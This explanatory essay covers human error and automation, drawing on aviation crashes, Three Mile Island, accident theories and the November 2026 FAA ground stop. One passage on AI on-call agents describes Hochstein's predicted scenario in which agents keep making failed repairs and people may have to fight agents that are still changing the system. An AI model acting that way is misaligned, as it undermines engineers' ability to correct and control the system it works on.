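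The House committee accused Boeing of "concealing the very existence of MCAS" from pilots (Shepardson, 2020, *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes*). It also blamed both the pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo and Boeing's influence over the people who were supposed to oversee it (JURIST, 2020, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*). The committee wrote that the crashes were "not the result of a singular failure, technical mistake or mismanaged event" (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*).

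Replacing the pilots with a computer would not obviously have saved either aircraft. A computer that used the same sensor would have received the same false reading, and the people who chose to rely on one sensor would still have designed the system. An investigator who looked only for the last failure in the sequence, as NHTSA's investigators did with car crashes, might nevertheless have blamed the pilots.

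### How much skill do people lose?

Accident reports can show that a crew lacked practice, but not how quickly skill fades in general. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) lists "capability erosion" among six risks that recur in fields from journalism to defence. However, the paper is a review of existing work, and direct measurements of skill loss are much rarer than warnings about it.

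The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The doctors then used it for some examinations but not others, depending on the date.

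The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those in the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before and 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) after. Allowing for chance, the fall was between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The doctors may have come to rely on the system's marks and searched less carefully without them.

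A heavier workload may also explain the lower detection rate. In the second period, the doctors also performed 734 examinations with AI, for a total of 1,382, which is 74 percent more than before, and people who are working faster may miss more. AI raises the detection rate in most trials, but in these examinations the rate with AI was 25.3 percent, lower than the doctors had achieved without it a few months earlier. Either the doctors had lost so much skill that it outweighed the help from AI, or something else, such as the workload or a different mix of patients, was making adenomas harder to find in the second period. The study is a good reason to look for skill loss elsewhere, but it doesn't establish that three months with AI made these doctors worse.

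Pilots seem to lose some skills faster than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator while switching off more and more of the automation. The pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly sound, even among those who rarely practised it. They had much more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Bainbridge had worried about both manual and cognitive skills. If these results are typical, an hour of hand-flying each month would preserve the manual skills, which need less help.

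People can also rely too much on a machine without losing any skill. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made the suggestions wrong for 12 of the last 40 images. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to 46 percent. A hospital that relies on its radiologists to catch the AI's mistakes should expect them to miss many.

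### The rescues that disappear with the operator

Operators also prevent accidents, and NASA researchers tried to estimate how often. Holbrook and colleagues (2019), in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, started from an earlier finding that pilots deal with an equipment malfunction on about 20 percent of normal flights. Airlines made about 244 million flights between 2007 and 2016, so pilots would have managed a malfunction on some 49 million of them. Human error played a part in roughly 310 accidents over the same period.

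Pilots prevented fewer than 49 million crashes, because most malfunctions are minor and a computer could handle many of them. But if even one in 10,000 would have ended in an accident without a pilot, pilots prevented about 4,900 accidents, many more than they contributed to. Nobody knows the true fraction, so counting pilot errors is little help in deciding whether to remove pilots.

On the evening before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor, and MCAS pushed the nose down on that flight too. The crew, who had an off-duty pilot with them in the cockpit, switched off the motor that MCAS used to move the tail, then flew on to Jakarta and landed safely. Because their defect report was incomplete, their success helped hide how dangerous the fault was.

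The most famous rescue of this kind took place in a Soviet bunker on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty when the satellite warning system signalled that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. His job was to pass the warning to his superiors, who would have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate, but he told them it was a false alarm.

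Petrov had several reasons. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. The satellite system was new, and he did not fully trust it. Ground radar showed nothing, though it could not yet have confirmed an attack. He later admitted that he had never been certain. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

It isn't clear that Petrov prevented a war, because his superiors might also have doubted the warning. The decision also depended on who happened to be working that night. Petrov was an engineer by training, and he told the BBC thirty years later that his colleagues were all professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders. He thought they would have reported an attack. His decision was probably a violation by Reason's definition, since he deliberately departed from procedure, and a system that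 prevented all violations would have prevented this one too.

Twenty years later, American crews in Iraq were in a similar position and did not intervene. Their Patriot missile batteries identified targets automatically and fired unless somebody stopped them. Breaking Defense reports that one battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. Part of the software came from an older system for stopping nuclear missiles high in the atmosphere, where almost anything on the radar would be hostile. The operators did not know that it was biased towards shooting. The army then put the launchers on standby. When a faulty sensor reported an incoming missile, an officer ordered the crews to bring the launchers to "ready", intending them to prepare to fire. The launchers reconnected to a computer that was still in automatic mode, and it fired, killing a US Navy pilot.

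John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, concluded that a system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. So an operator's presence is not enough. Petrov knew his system well enough to doubt it, and he had a reason to look for a mistake. An organisation that keeps operators as a safeguard but lets their knowledge fade may be paying people who can no longer catch the system's mistakes.

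### What if AI also designs, repairs and supervises?

So far the errors have come from people who designed, maintained, approved or watched the machines. A supporter of automation can reply that AI will do those jobs too. An AI engineer would not hide a defect to meet a deadline unless somebody had built or trained it badly, and an AI supervisor would not lose concentration after half an hour.

Companies that build AI are a good place to look for remaining human error, because they have the best systems and a strong reason to use them. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt. The figure counts any involvement, whether an engineer caught a serious error or only described what the code should do. It therefore doesn't show how often people prevented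 mistakes, but they had a chance to make or catch one in nearly nine out of ten changes.

That share could fall quickly. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that in November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Results at OpenAI are uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents complete 46 percent of multi-hour research tasks without help, but fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs its models. They did much better at checking on training runs, which is encouraging for automated supervision because Bainbridge thought people could not watch a long process in which little happens.

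Original design seems harder to automate. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether AI agents could discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the agents had never seen. The agents' best attempts achieved 15 percent of the published technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

Software companies are already arguing about automated repair. When an online service fails at night, an alarm wakes an on-call engineer. Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, proposes giving this job to AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps without a person approving each one. Tane points out that companies set their alarms to ignore small irregularities because waking an engineer is expensive. Agents could instead investigate thousands of weak signals, dismiss the false alarms, correct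 the real faults and call a person only for something new. Tane has an interest in this idea because he is building a company on it, but others are already doing something similar. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes how an engineer learned at 10 p.m. that about 44 software tests were not running. He asked the company's AI, which found that they had disappeared when somebody turned on a new feature that morning.

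In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), Lorin Hochstein, who studies software failures, accepts that agents will fix many faults but worries about a fault that is too difficult for them but that they try to fix anyway. In his scenario, their first few repairs make it worse. By the time people step in, they have to understand the original fault and everything the agents have changed, and they may have to fight agents that are still making changes. Hochstein compares this with the Air France 447 and 737 MAX crashes, where the unexpected behaviour of a complex control system contributed. This is a prediction, and he does not describe a case where it has happened.

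Where human error remains depends largely on what the agents may do without permission. Tane would have them make some repairs automatically and propose others for an engineer to approve. Requiring approval would prevent a series of failed repairs from going unnoticed. But an engineer who has not investigated a fault for a year may judge a proposal poorly at three in the morning, with customers complaining and a confidently worded explanation on the screen. The radiologists had more time and still accepted many wrong suggestions. Tane wants engineers to spend their time on judgement instead of searching records, but searching records helps them learn how the system works. *The Ironies of AI²*, a talk to engineers by Reed (2026), also applies Bainbridge's ironies to AI and software failures.

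A company could require an agent to stop and call a person after one failed repair. That would make Hochstein's scenario less likely. But somebody has to set the limit in advance and define what counts as a failed repair, and they could get either wrong.

Suppose AI systems become good enough to do all of this without people. In the town, one AI writes the brake software, another tests it, a third watches the buses and a fourth sends robots to repair them, so no mechanic can mount a camera at the wrong angle. The council still decides how many spare buses to buy, how long passengers may wait and who can stop the fleet. If AI makes those decisions too, the only human error left may be the decision to trust it with them. The buses will not necessarily be safer, because a badly designed brake is just as dangerous if an AI designed it. Whether there are fewer such brakes depends on how good the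 AI is.

### Can mathematics remove the remaining errors?

Engineers can sometimes use formal verification to prove that software is correct. They write an exact description of what a program should do, called a specification, and then construct a mathematical proof that the program always meets it. A computer checks every step. Testing can cover only some of the situations a program might meet, but a proof covers every situation the specification describes.

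Verification by proof works for real systems. In *seL4*, Klein and colleagues (2009) verified the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code. The proof took around 20 person-years, including work on the tools. AI systems can now write long proofs of this kind, so verification is taking less human work and engineers may be able to verify much more software. Coding errors could largely disappear from the parts of a program that a proof covers.

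But a proof only shows that the software meets its specification, and the specification can be wrong. Suppose the town's engineers prove that a bus never opens its doors unless its speed is zero, and the software calculates the speed from the turning of the wheels. If a bus brakes hard on ice and its wheels lock, the calculated speed is zero and the doors can open while the bus is still sliding. The proof contains no mistake, but the engineers did not consider that a bus can move when its wheels aren't turning.

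MCAS is a real example of this. It pushed the plane's nose down when its sensor indicated too steep an angle, as Boeing had intended. Proving that the code matched that intention would not have fixed the reliance on one sensor, the assumption that pilots would respond within three seconds, or the pilots' ignorance of the system.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 errors in three verified systems that run across several computers. The errors came from assumptions the proofs relied on, mostly where verified software met unverified software, and a few were in the specifications themselves. AI could help here too, by searching for situations the engineers forgot, but it could not settle what the engineers should want, such as whether a bus with smoke on board should open its doors while still rolling.

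### One correction for every machine

Supporters of automation can fairly answer much of this by pointing out that a machine need not repeat a fault that engineers have understood and removed. Engineers can correct a software fault in every vehicle, and the correction lasts, whereas what a driver learns from a near miss usually helps only that driver. People will also always make new slips of the kind Reason made with his teapot, and their training wears off. After Air France 447, airlines had to retrain thousands of pilots to recognise a stall, and they have to keep doing so as pilots retire and memories fade.

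The 737 MAX shows how well this can work. Boeing changed MCAS so that it turns on only if the aircraft's two sensors agree, responds only once to a false reading and never pushes harder than the pilots can counter with the control column. Every aircraft in the fleet received the change, and no MAX has crashed because of MCAS since. If the number of design errors is fixed and engineers gradually remove them, the machines should become safer every year.

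However, engineers keep introducing new errors in new versions. MCAS, for example, was added to an aircraft that had flown for decades without it. An update also spreads a mistake as efficiently as a correction, as happened with the faulty brake update to the town's buses.

A correction helps only after people have found the fault, agreed that it is serious and finished the repair. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing began work on new software for the 737 MAX, while the FAA instructed airlines to remind pilots of an existing procedure for a runaway tail control. The aircraft kept flying, and pilots were expected to handle the fault if it happened again. Regulators grounded the fleet in March 2019, after the Ethiopian crash, and the MAX did not carry passengers again until December 2020.

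## How do small failures combine into a large accident?

The iced-up speed probes on Air France 447 and the faulty sensor on the Lion Air jet were small faults, and neither made a crash inevitable. Researchers have debated for more than forty years how such faults turn into disasters. Much of the debate goes back to the accident on 28 March 1979 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, where about half of a reactor core melted.

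### Three Mile Island, minute by minute

The reactor heated water in a closed loop of pipes. Pumps pushed this water through the core and then through steam generators, where it boiled water in a separate loop to make steam for a turbine. High pressure kept the water in the reactor loop from boiling. A tank called the pressuriser, which held water with steam above it, kept that pressure steady. No instrument measured how much water covered the core, so the operators judged whether the loop was full from the water level in the pressuriser.

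President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate the accident, and its 1979 report gives the sequence of events. Workers had spent much of the night trying to clear a blocked filter in the loop that fed the steam generators. Just after 4:00 a.m. the pumps in that loop stopped, probably because some water had leaked into an air line that controlled the filter's valves. The turbine then shut down automatically. Such pumps stop from time to time at power stations, and this station had several safeguards for when they did.

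Less heat was leaving the reactor loop, so its pressure rose. After three seconds, a relief valve on top of the pressuriser opened to let off steam. After eight seconds, control rods dropped into the core and stopped the nuclear chain reaction, although the fuel still gave off heat from radioactive decay. After 13 seconds, the pressure had fallen far enough for the relief valve to close, but the valve stuck open.

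The valve's light on the control panel went out. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it meant only that the electrical signal holding the valve open had stopped. Cooling water escaped through the open valve for more than two hours.

Three emergency pumps had meanwhile started, but none of their water reached the steam generators because two valves in the pipes were shut. Somebody had probably closed them for a test two days earlier and forgotten to reopen them. Each valve had a light on the panel, but a maintenance tag covered one and nobody noticed the other. An operator found the mistake after eight minutes and opened the valves. The commission judged that the delay made little difference to the outcome, except that it distracted the operators at the worst time.

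Two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure triggered another safeguard, which began to inject about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor loop. The commission concluded that if the operators had left it running, the accident would have been insignificant. But the water level in the pressuriser was rising, and they had been trained never to let that tank fill. Without its cushion of steam, a surge in pressure could break a pipe. About four and a half minutes into the accident, they shut off one injection pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

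The level was rising because of the leak, as water rushed up towards the open valve at the top of the pressuriser. About a minute after the operators cut the injection, water elsewhere in the loop began to boil, and the steam pushed still more water into the pressuriser. The gauge showed the pressuriser's level correctly, but that level no longer indicated how much water was in the core.

Other readings could have revealed the leak. The pipe below the relief valve was hot, but it had been hot for weeks because one of the valves leaked slightly. The escaping water ran into a drain tank, whose gauges were on the back of the control panel. At 4:11 an alarm warned of water at the bottom of the reactor building. But more than 100 alarms had gone off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. The printer that listed the alarms eventually fell more than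 two and a half hours behind.

Soon after 5:00 the main pumps began to shake because there was steam in the water. To protect them, the operators turned off two pumps at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41, which stopped the flow that had still been cooling the core. The top of the core boiled dry and the fuel began to break up. At 6:22, after a supervisor had arrived for the next shift, the operators closed a backup valve below the one that had stuck. They did not restore steady cooling until the evening.

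The reactor never ran again, but its thick concrete building held in almost all of the radioactive material, and the average dose to people nearby was less than that of a chest X-ray.

None of the faults was serious on its own. The station could cope with a loss of the main pumps. The closed valves caused an eight-minute delay. Closing the backup valve would have stopped the leak at once. The accident was mainly a chain of events. The stuck valve raised the water level in the pressuriser, and that level led the operators to cut off the water. The closed valves were a separate coincidence.

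### Perrow's two conditions

The commission blamed the operators for turning a minor incident into a serious accident, though it also blamed their training, the control room, the companies involved and the regulator. Charles Perrow, a sociologist who had written a paper for the commission, thought even this was too hard on the operators. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he counted four failures in the first 13 seconds: the pumps, the closed valves, the stuck valve and the misleading light. The operators could not have known about any of them at the time. The need to keep injecting water became obvious only after investigators had worked out what was happening inside the pipes.

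Perrow concluded that some systems will have such accidents however well people run them, because they have two properties. One is interactive complexity, which means that a system's parts affect one another in ways its designers and operators did not foresee and cannot easily see. In the imaginary town, a stalled bus that holds up the buses behind it is a simple, or "linear", interaction, because anyone on the street can see what has happened. If the heaters at the bus depot overload a cable that also supplies traffic lights on the other side of town, the interaction is complex, because the engineer who comes to repair the lights has no reason to think of the depot.

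Reactors have many interactions of this kind. Pipes and pumps often serve more than one purpose, and unrelated parts sit close together. Operators also have to infer what is happening from indirect measurements, as they did with the pressuriser level.

The other property is tight coupling, in which a fault in one part reaches others quickly, with little slack or time to intervene. The operators at Three Mile Island could not pause the reactor while they thought, because the fuel went on producing heat. A university is loosely coupled. If a lecturer falls ill, the department can find a substitute, cancel the class or move it to the following week.

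Perrow drew a chart with interactions along one side and coupling along the other, and placed industries on it.

| | Mostly linear interactions | Mostly complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, power grids, rail transport | Nuclear power stations, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing, the post office | Universities, mining, research companies |

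A system needs both properties to be prone to what Perrow called normal accidents, which are caused by several failures interacting in ways nobody foresaw. When a dam bursts, the water arrives very quickly, but people understand why. Universities have many unforeseen interactions, but they also have time to sort them out. Perrow did not use "normal" to mean frequent. He thought that most accidents, even in nuclear power stations and aircraft, came from the failure of one part, with consequences that engineers had expected.

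The chart is less precise than it looks, because Perrow had no way to measure either property and placed the industries by his own judgement. The reasoning can also become circular, since almost any system looks complex after an accident has revealed a connection that nobody had noticed. To test the theory, somebody would have to rate systems before their accidents and then count how many accidents each had. Perrow's critics have mostly attacked a separate claim, that such accidents are unavoidable.

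### Slices with holes

James Reason's account is the best known, largely because it pictures each safeguard as a slice of Swiss cheese, with holes for its weaknesses. Some holes are operators' errors on the day, and others are latent failures already present in the system. A hazard that gets through one slice usually stops at the next, and engineers call this use of several safeguards defence in depth. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up.

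At Three Mile Island, the slices included the emergency pumps, the relief valve, the injection of water, the alarms and the operators. Reason would want to know who left the two valves shut, but he would care more about why the station had no reliable check for valves in the wrong position and who had approved the relief valve's indicator light. The last slice, the concrete building, had no hole. The model is probably most useful for showing why the same melted core was an expensive accident in Pennsylvania and could have been a disaster in a weaker building.

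The Swiss cheese model is less good at showing how one failure causes another. The holes in separate slices are independent, but the stuck valve both started the leak and produced the reading that led the operators to cut off the water. A designer who counts slices as independent safeguards may therefore think a system is much safer than it is.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make a related objection in *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on what AI developers could learn from earlier disasters. They describe the Swiss cheese model as an older idea that treats failure as random, while real risks depend on how a system is built. This is a fair criticism of the picture but not quite of Reason's own account. He wrote that the holes keep opening, closing and moving, and he traced many of them to managers' decisions. A single decision, such as cutting the maintenance budget, can weaken every slice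 at once.

### Drifting towards an accident

Reason's picture shows a system at the moment of the accident. Other researchers asked how the system had got into that state without anyone objecting. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets had failed in the cold, letting hot gas escape.

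In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan found that engineers had known about damage to the rings since the second shuttle flight, in 1981. The original design was never supposed to let hot gas reach them. When it did, the engineers studied the damage, calculated that the joint still had a margin of safety and recommended flying. The next shuttle came back safely, which seemed to confirm their judgement. A little more damage then looked like a small step from what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

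By the evening before the last launch, some engineers were alarmed because the forecast was far colder than for any earlier launch. They advised waiting until it was at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. After NASA's managers challenged the evidence, the engineers' own managers overruled them. Vaughan found that hardly anybody had broken a rule. By following NASA's procedures for accepting risks, the managers had come to accept this risk, flight by flight.

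Sidney Dekker, a former airline pilot who studies safety, generalised the idea in *Drift into Failure* (2011). One of his cases is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed into the Pacific in January 2000 with 88 people on board after the thread of a large screw in its tail wore away. In 1985 the airline's mechanics greased that screw every 700 flying hours. The airline then lengthened the interval to 1,000 hours, 1,200 and 1,600, and by 1996 it was eight months, or about 2,550 hours. The last interval was more than three times the first, but each extension started from an interval that had seemed safe so far.

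There was some drift at Three Mile Island too. A written procedure required operators to close the backup valve if the pipe below the relief valve got hotter than 130°F. With the slight leak, the pipe was often close to 200°F, and the station ran like that for weeks. The leak did no harm in itself, but because of it the operators got used to ignoring the reading that could have shown them the relief valve was open. Drift explains much less about the rest of the accident. One indicator light, for example, had been misleading since it was installed, and nobody had gradually come to accept it.

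Drift is easier to recognise afterwards than at the time. Organisations constantly relax precautions that turn out to be unnecessary, and most of those changes never hurt anyone. An airline that never lengthened a maintenance interval would waste a lot of money. Neither Vaughan nor Dekker offers a reliable way to tell, before an accident, which step goes too far.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

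Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects that describing accidents in terms of failures and holes leads investigators to look for something broken. In her view, accidents can happen when every component does what its designers intended. One of her examples is Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that disappeared during its descent in December 1999. Investigators thought the most likely explanation was that the jolt of the legs unfolding, high above the ground, set off the sensors meant to detect touchdown. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres up. The legs had unfolded properly, and the software met its written requirements. Engineers knew that the sensors might register the jolt, but nobody had told the programmers to ignore the signal.

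Leveson therefore treats safety as a control problem. For every hazard, she asks who or what controls it, what information about the system's state that controller acts on, and what feedback would correct errors in that information. The controller can be a person, a computer or a government agency.

At Three Mile Island, the operators believed the valve was closed and the loop was full, and the instruments they trusted most supported both beliefs. The light had not failed, so a more reliable light would not have helped. They needed a light connected to the valve itself, which US regulators required after the accident. But the valve did break, so Three Mile Island is only a partial example of Leveson's point.

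Kroll and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. They argue that a high score on a safety benchmark describes a component, the AI model, and does not establish that a hospital or bank using the model is safe.

Investigators will act differently depending on which account they follow. One who uses the Swiss cheese model will look for missing or weak safeguards and may add another. Perrow warned that an extra safeguard also adds parts that can interact, as when a new alarm distracts operators from a more important one. Leveson would first check whether the existing controllers are getting the right information.

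### Did anybody know?

Perrow's theory depends on the claim that nobody could have foreseen the interaction. In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), the sociologist Andrew Hopkins disputed this for Perrow's main example, with strong evidence. In September 1977, the same kind of relief valve as at Three Mile Island stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio reactor also built by Babcock & Wilcox. The level in the pressuriser rose, and the operators cut back the water they were injecting. They were luckier than the Three Mile Island operators because the reactor was running at only 9 percent power and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes.

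Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, saw what could have happened, and in February 1978 he wrote a memo urging the company to tell operators not to cut the injection too early. Colleagues passed the question around, and the advice still had not reached Three Mile Island by the time of the accident 13 months later. Valves of this type had stuck open at least nine times before the accident. Hopkins concluded that the accident was a familiar failure of management, in which an organisation was warned and did not act.

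Kroll and colleagues extend the argument to disasters in general. They argue that the hazards behind such events were well known but that social, political and economic pressures kept people from acting, and they call it a misconception that disasters come from "inherently unforeseeable interactions". One of their clearest cases is Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk department ran a test that showed the bank's bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates. The department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and depositors withdrew so much money that it collapsed.

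Chernobyl fits their argument less well. Kroll and colleagues write that investigators found no specific component failure and no departure from procedure by the operators, but Reason found both a slip and violations. In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency's experts took a position between the two, withdrawing some of their earlier accusations against the operators and putting more of the blame on the reactor's design. One flaw was that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the power. Engineers had observed this at another reactor in 1983, but the operators on duty that night did not know that shutting down the reactor could make it explode.

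A warning looks clearer after the accident it predicted. Investigators look for the memo that was right and rarely count the memos that predicted accidents that never happened. If engineers at Babcock & Wilcox wrote hundreds of warnings a year, missing one is easier to understand. Kroll and colleagues chose famous disasters, so their cases can't show how often organisations ignore a known hazard without an accident.

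Even so, Hopkins seems to be right that somebody outside the control room already understood the problem at Three Mile Island. Dunn had described the particular mistake the operators would make and how to prevent it, and a near-identical incident had already happened. But this didn't help the four or so people in the control room, who had never seen Dunn's memo. Perrow was right that they could not understand what was happening.

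Perrow later wrote that Bhopal, Chernobyl and *Challenger* were not normal accidents, because ordinary mismanagement explained them. So both sides agree that most famous disasters involved ignored warnings, but they disagree about whether a well-managed organisation that heeded every reasonable warning would still have a few disasters. That is much harder to test, because such organisations and their accidents are both rare.

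### The air traffic stoppage of November 2026

We can try out these accounts on a more recent case, though the official investigation is not yet complete. On Friday 13 November 2026, the FAA, which regulates airlines and runs US air traffic control, stopped departures nationwide for over four hours. It was the longest such stoppage since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The trouble started at an FAA radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where L3Harris, the contractor that operates the agency's telecommunications network, was replacing an old copper connection with fibre. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports the explanation that the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress on 1 December. Technicians failed to install a new router on 21 October. When they tried again on 13 November, the router still did not configure properly because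 the fibre line had a flaw. A technician "ultimately forced it through", which set off a flood of messages on the backup copper line that spread through the network.

The FAA measured roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, more than older equipment could handle (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). Radar and radio signals cut in and out at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic, at times on both the main and backup lines. An early report in CircleID's *FAA Nationwide Ground Stop Raises Concerns Over Aging Telecommunications Infrastructure* had put the number at all 22. The network recovered when L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where a router installed a few weeks earlier had also malfunctioned.

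The FAA says the problem began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. According to CircleID, the order to stop departures came at 3:54 p.m. and was canceled at 8:19 p.m., so the stoppage lasted about four hours and 25 minutes. Reports of nearly five hours seem to include the time from 3:30.

The number of flights affected varies more, mainly because people counted different things. Silverman's *FAA must rethink when upgrades are made after nationwide ground stop* (2026) gives the FAA's figure as about 12,462 cancellations, 9,082 of them by major airlines. The agency added that the stoppage did not directly cause all of them. ABC News' *More than 12,500 flights canceled Friday and Saturday* (2026) gives almost the same total, so the FAA's figure probably covers both days.

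Larger numbers usually include delays. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Over 22,000 US Flights Canceled or Delayed After FAA Ground Stop* (2026) repeats a post that counts roughly 10,000 cancellations and 7,000 delays on Friday. That total of 17,000 is close to the 18,000 "disrupted" flights in AiSeek's *FAA ground stop on Nov. 13 disrupted about 18,000 flights* (2026). Saturday's disruption would account for the rest of the 22,000. The Friday cancellations also fit the FAA's figure. By 8:30 on Saturday morning, another 3,262 departures were cancelled or not expected to fly, according to Airways Magazine's *U.S. Flight Disruption Continues After FAA Lifts Ground Stop*, bringing the total to about 13,000. The exception is *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure* (Richardson, 2026), which reports nearly 20,000 cancellations and thousands more delays. No other count supports this,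 and the 20,000 may be a combined total of cancellations and delays that was mislabelled.

### Who or what was at fault?

Everyone involved agrees that a flood of messages from newly installed routers overwhelmed the network, but they explain the flood differently. On 30 November L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which it did not name, and said the change from copper to fibre had made the problem worse. The FAA had already said the flood began in routers made by Juniper, and Juniper's owner said the device "functioned as it was configured by the installer", as Hanson reports. Bedford attributed the flood to a bad installation on a flawed line.

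On 2 December Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, told senators that L3Harris had misconfigured the router, creating a data loop, and had not monitored the network properly. He also admitted that the FAA's supervision had been inadequate, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). His department then asked its inspector general to investigate the company, including whether it had misrepresented its testing. L3Harris welcomed the investigation but disputed Duffy's claim that it had not handed over its test logs.

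These explanations can all be true. A badly configured router on a faulty line might send a flood of messages that a compatible network would have handled. But each speaker has an interest in who is blamed. L3Harris could lose work, Juniper's owner sells routers, and Duffy is responsible for the FAA and wants Congress to provide $50 billion to modernise its equipment.

The flaw in the fibre at El Dorado probably isn't the whole explanation, because the router in Amarillo also had problems. Unless the line there had a similar flaw, the two sites must have shared something else, such as the type of router or the way L3Harris set it up. Because of this possibility, the FAA switched off the function responsible on more than 60 other Juniper routers. It also paused further Juniper installations, and Airways Magazine's *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop* found no public announcement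 by 2 December that they had resumed. L3Harris asked the manufacturer for a software change but did not say whether it had received one.

Perrow's theory fits the spread of the failure well. A controller in another state had no way to connect a flickering radar with a router at a radio site in Arkansas, and the flood moved through the network faster than technicians could trace it. Air traffic was less tightly coupled than the network, so aircraft in the air could carry on and land while those on the ground waited. The stoppage worked as a safeguard, but it was very disruptive.

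In Reason's terms, the holes included a failed first attempt that should have been a warning, weak monitoring, weak supervision and a backup line that carried the flood instead of containing it. If the routers really were incompatible, the case also fits Leveson's point that two devices may each work properly and still fail together. The flawed backup line and the reported configuration error make this another impure example, like Three Mile Island.

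There are also signs of drift. The FAA normally does such work at night in major facilities but allowed it by day at remote sites because the risk seemed low. Silverman reports that Duffy told CBS News technicians had done similar work thousands of times without incident. That record was evidence of safety, as the shuttle's safe returns had been, but it was weak evidence about a router that had already failed to work once.

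The FAA had warnings of the general hazard. In 2009 a technician from Harris, L3Harris's predecessor, set up a router wrongly and caused an FAA outage that delayed 820 flights. In September 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that the FAA was modernising at "unprecedented speed" and risked disrupting air traffic. It had found 11,389 separate project schedules that nobody had combined into one. Neither warning described a flood of messages spreading through a backup line, and Bedford said he was surprised that one router in a remote place could do this. The inspector general's findings on testing could help decide between Hopkins's explanation and Perrow's. Hopkins's would be better if L3Harris had seen the flooding in a test, and Perrow's would be better if careful testing had shown nothing.

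### The other outages that month

The stoppage was one of several failures in less than a week. Microsoft's email service went down on Thursday 12 November, and users in more than 70 countries reported problems. The following Monday, customers of Chase, Bank of America and other large banks had trouble reaching their accounts, and United Airlines delayed departures for about 90 minutes. On Tuesday, several Apple services and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) failed, according to Kuo (2026), in *Patch Me If You Can*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds the business software company Workday to the list and notes that every organisation denied that hackers were the root cause. Most blamed an upgrade or repair that had gone wrong.

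Many people suspected that rushed software repairs, or "patches", were a shared cause. AI tools have become very good at finding security flaws, so companies have to patch far more of them in a hurry, and a rushed patch can break the system it is meant to protect. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio also said that companies' patching was causing some short-term disruption.

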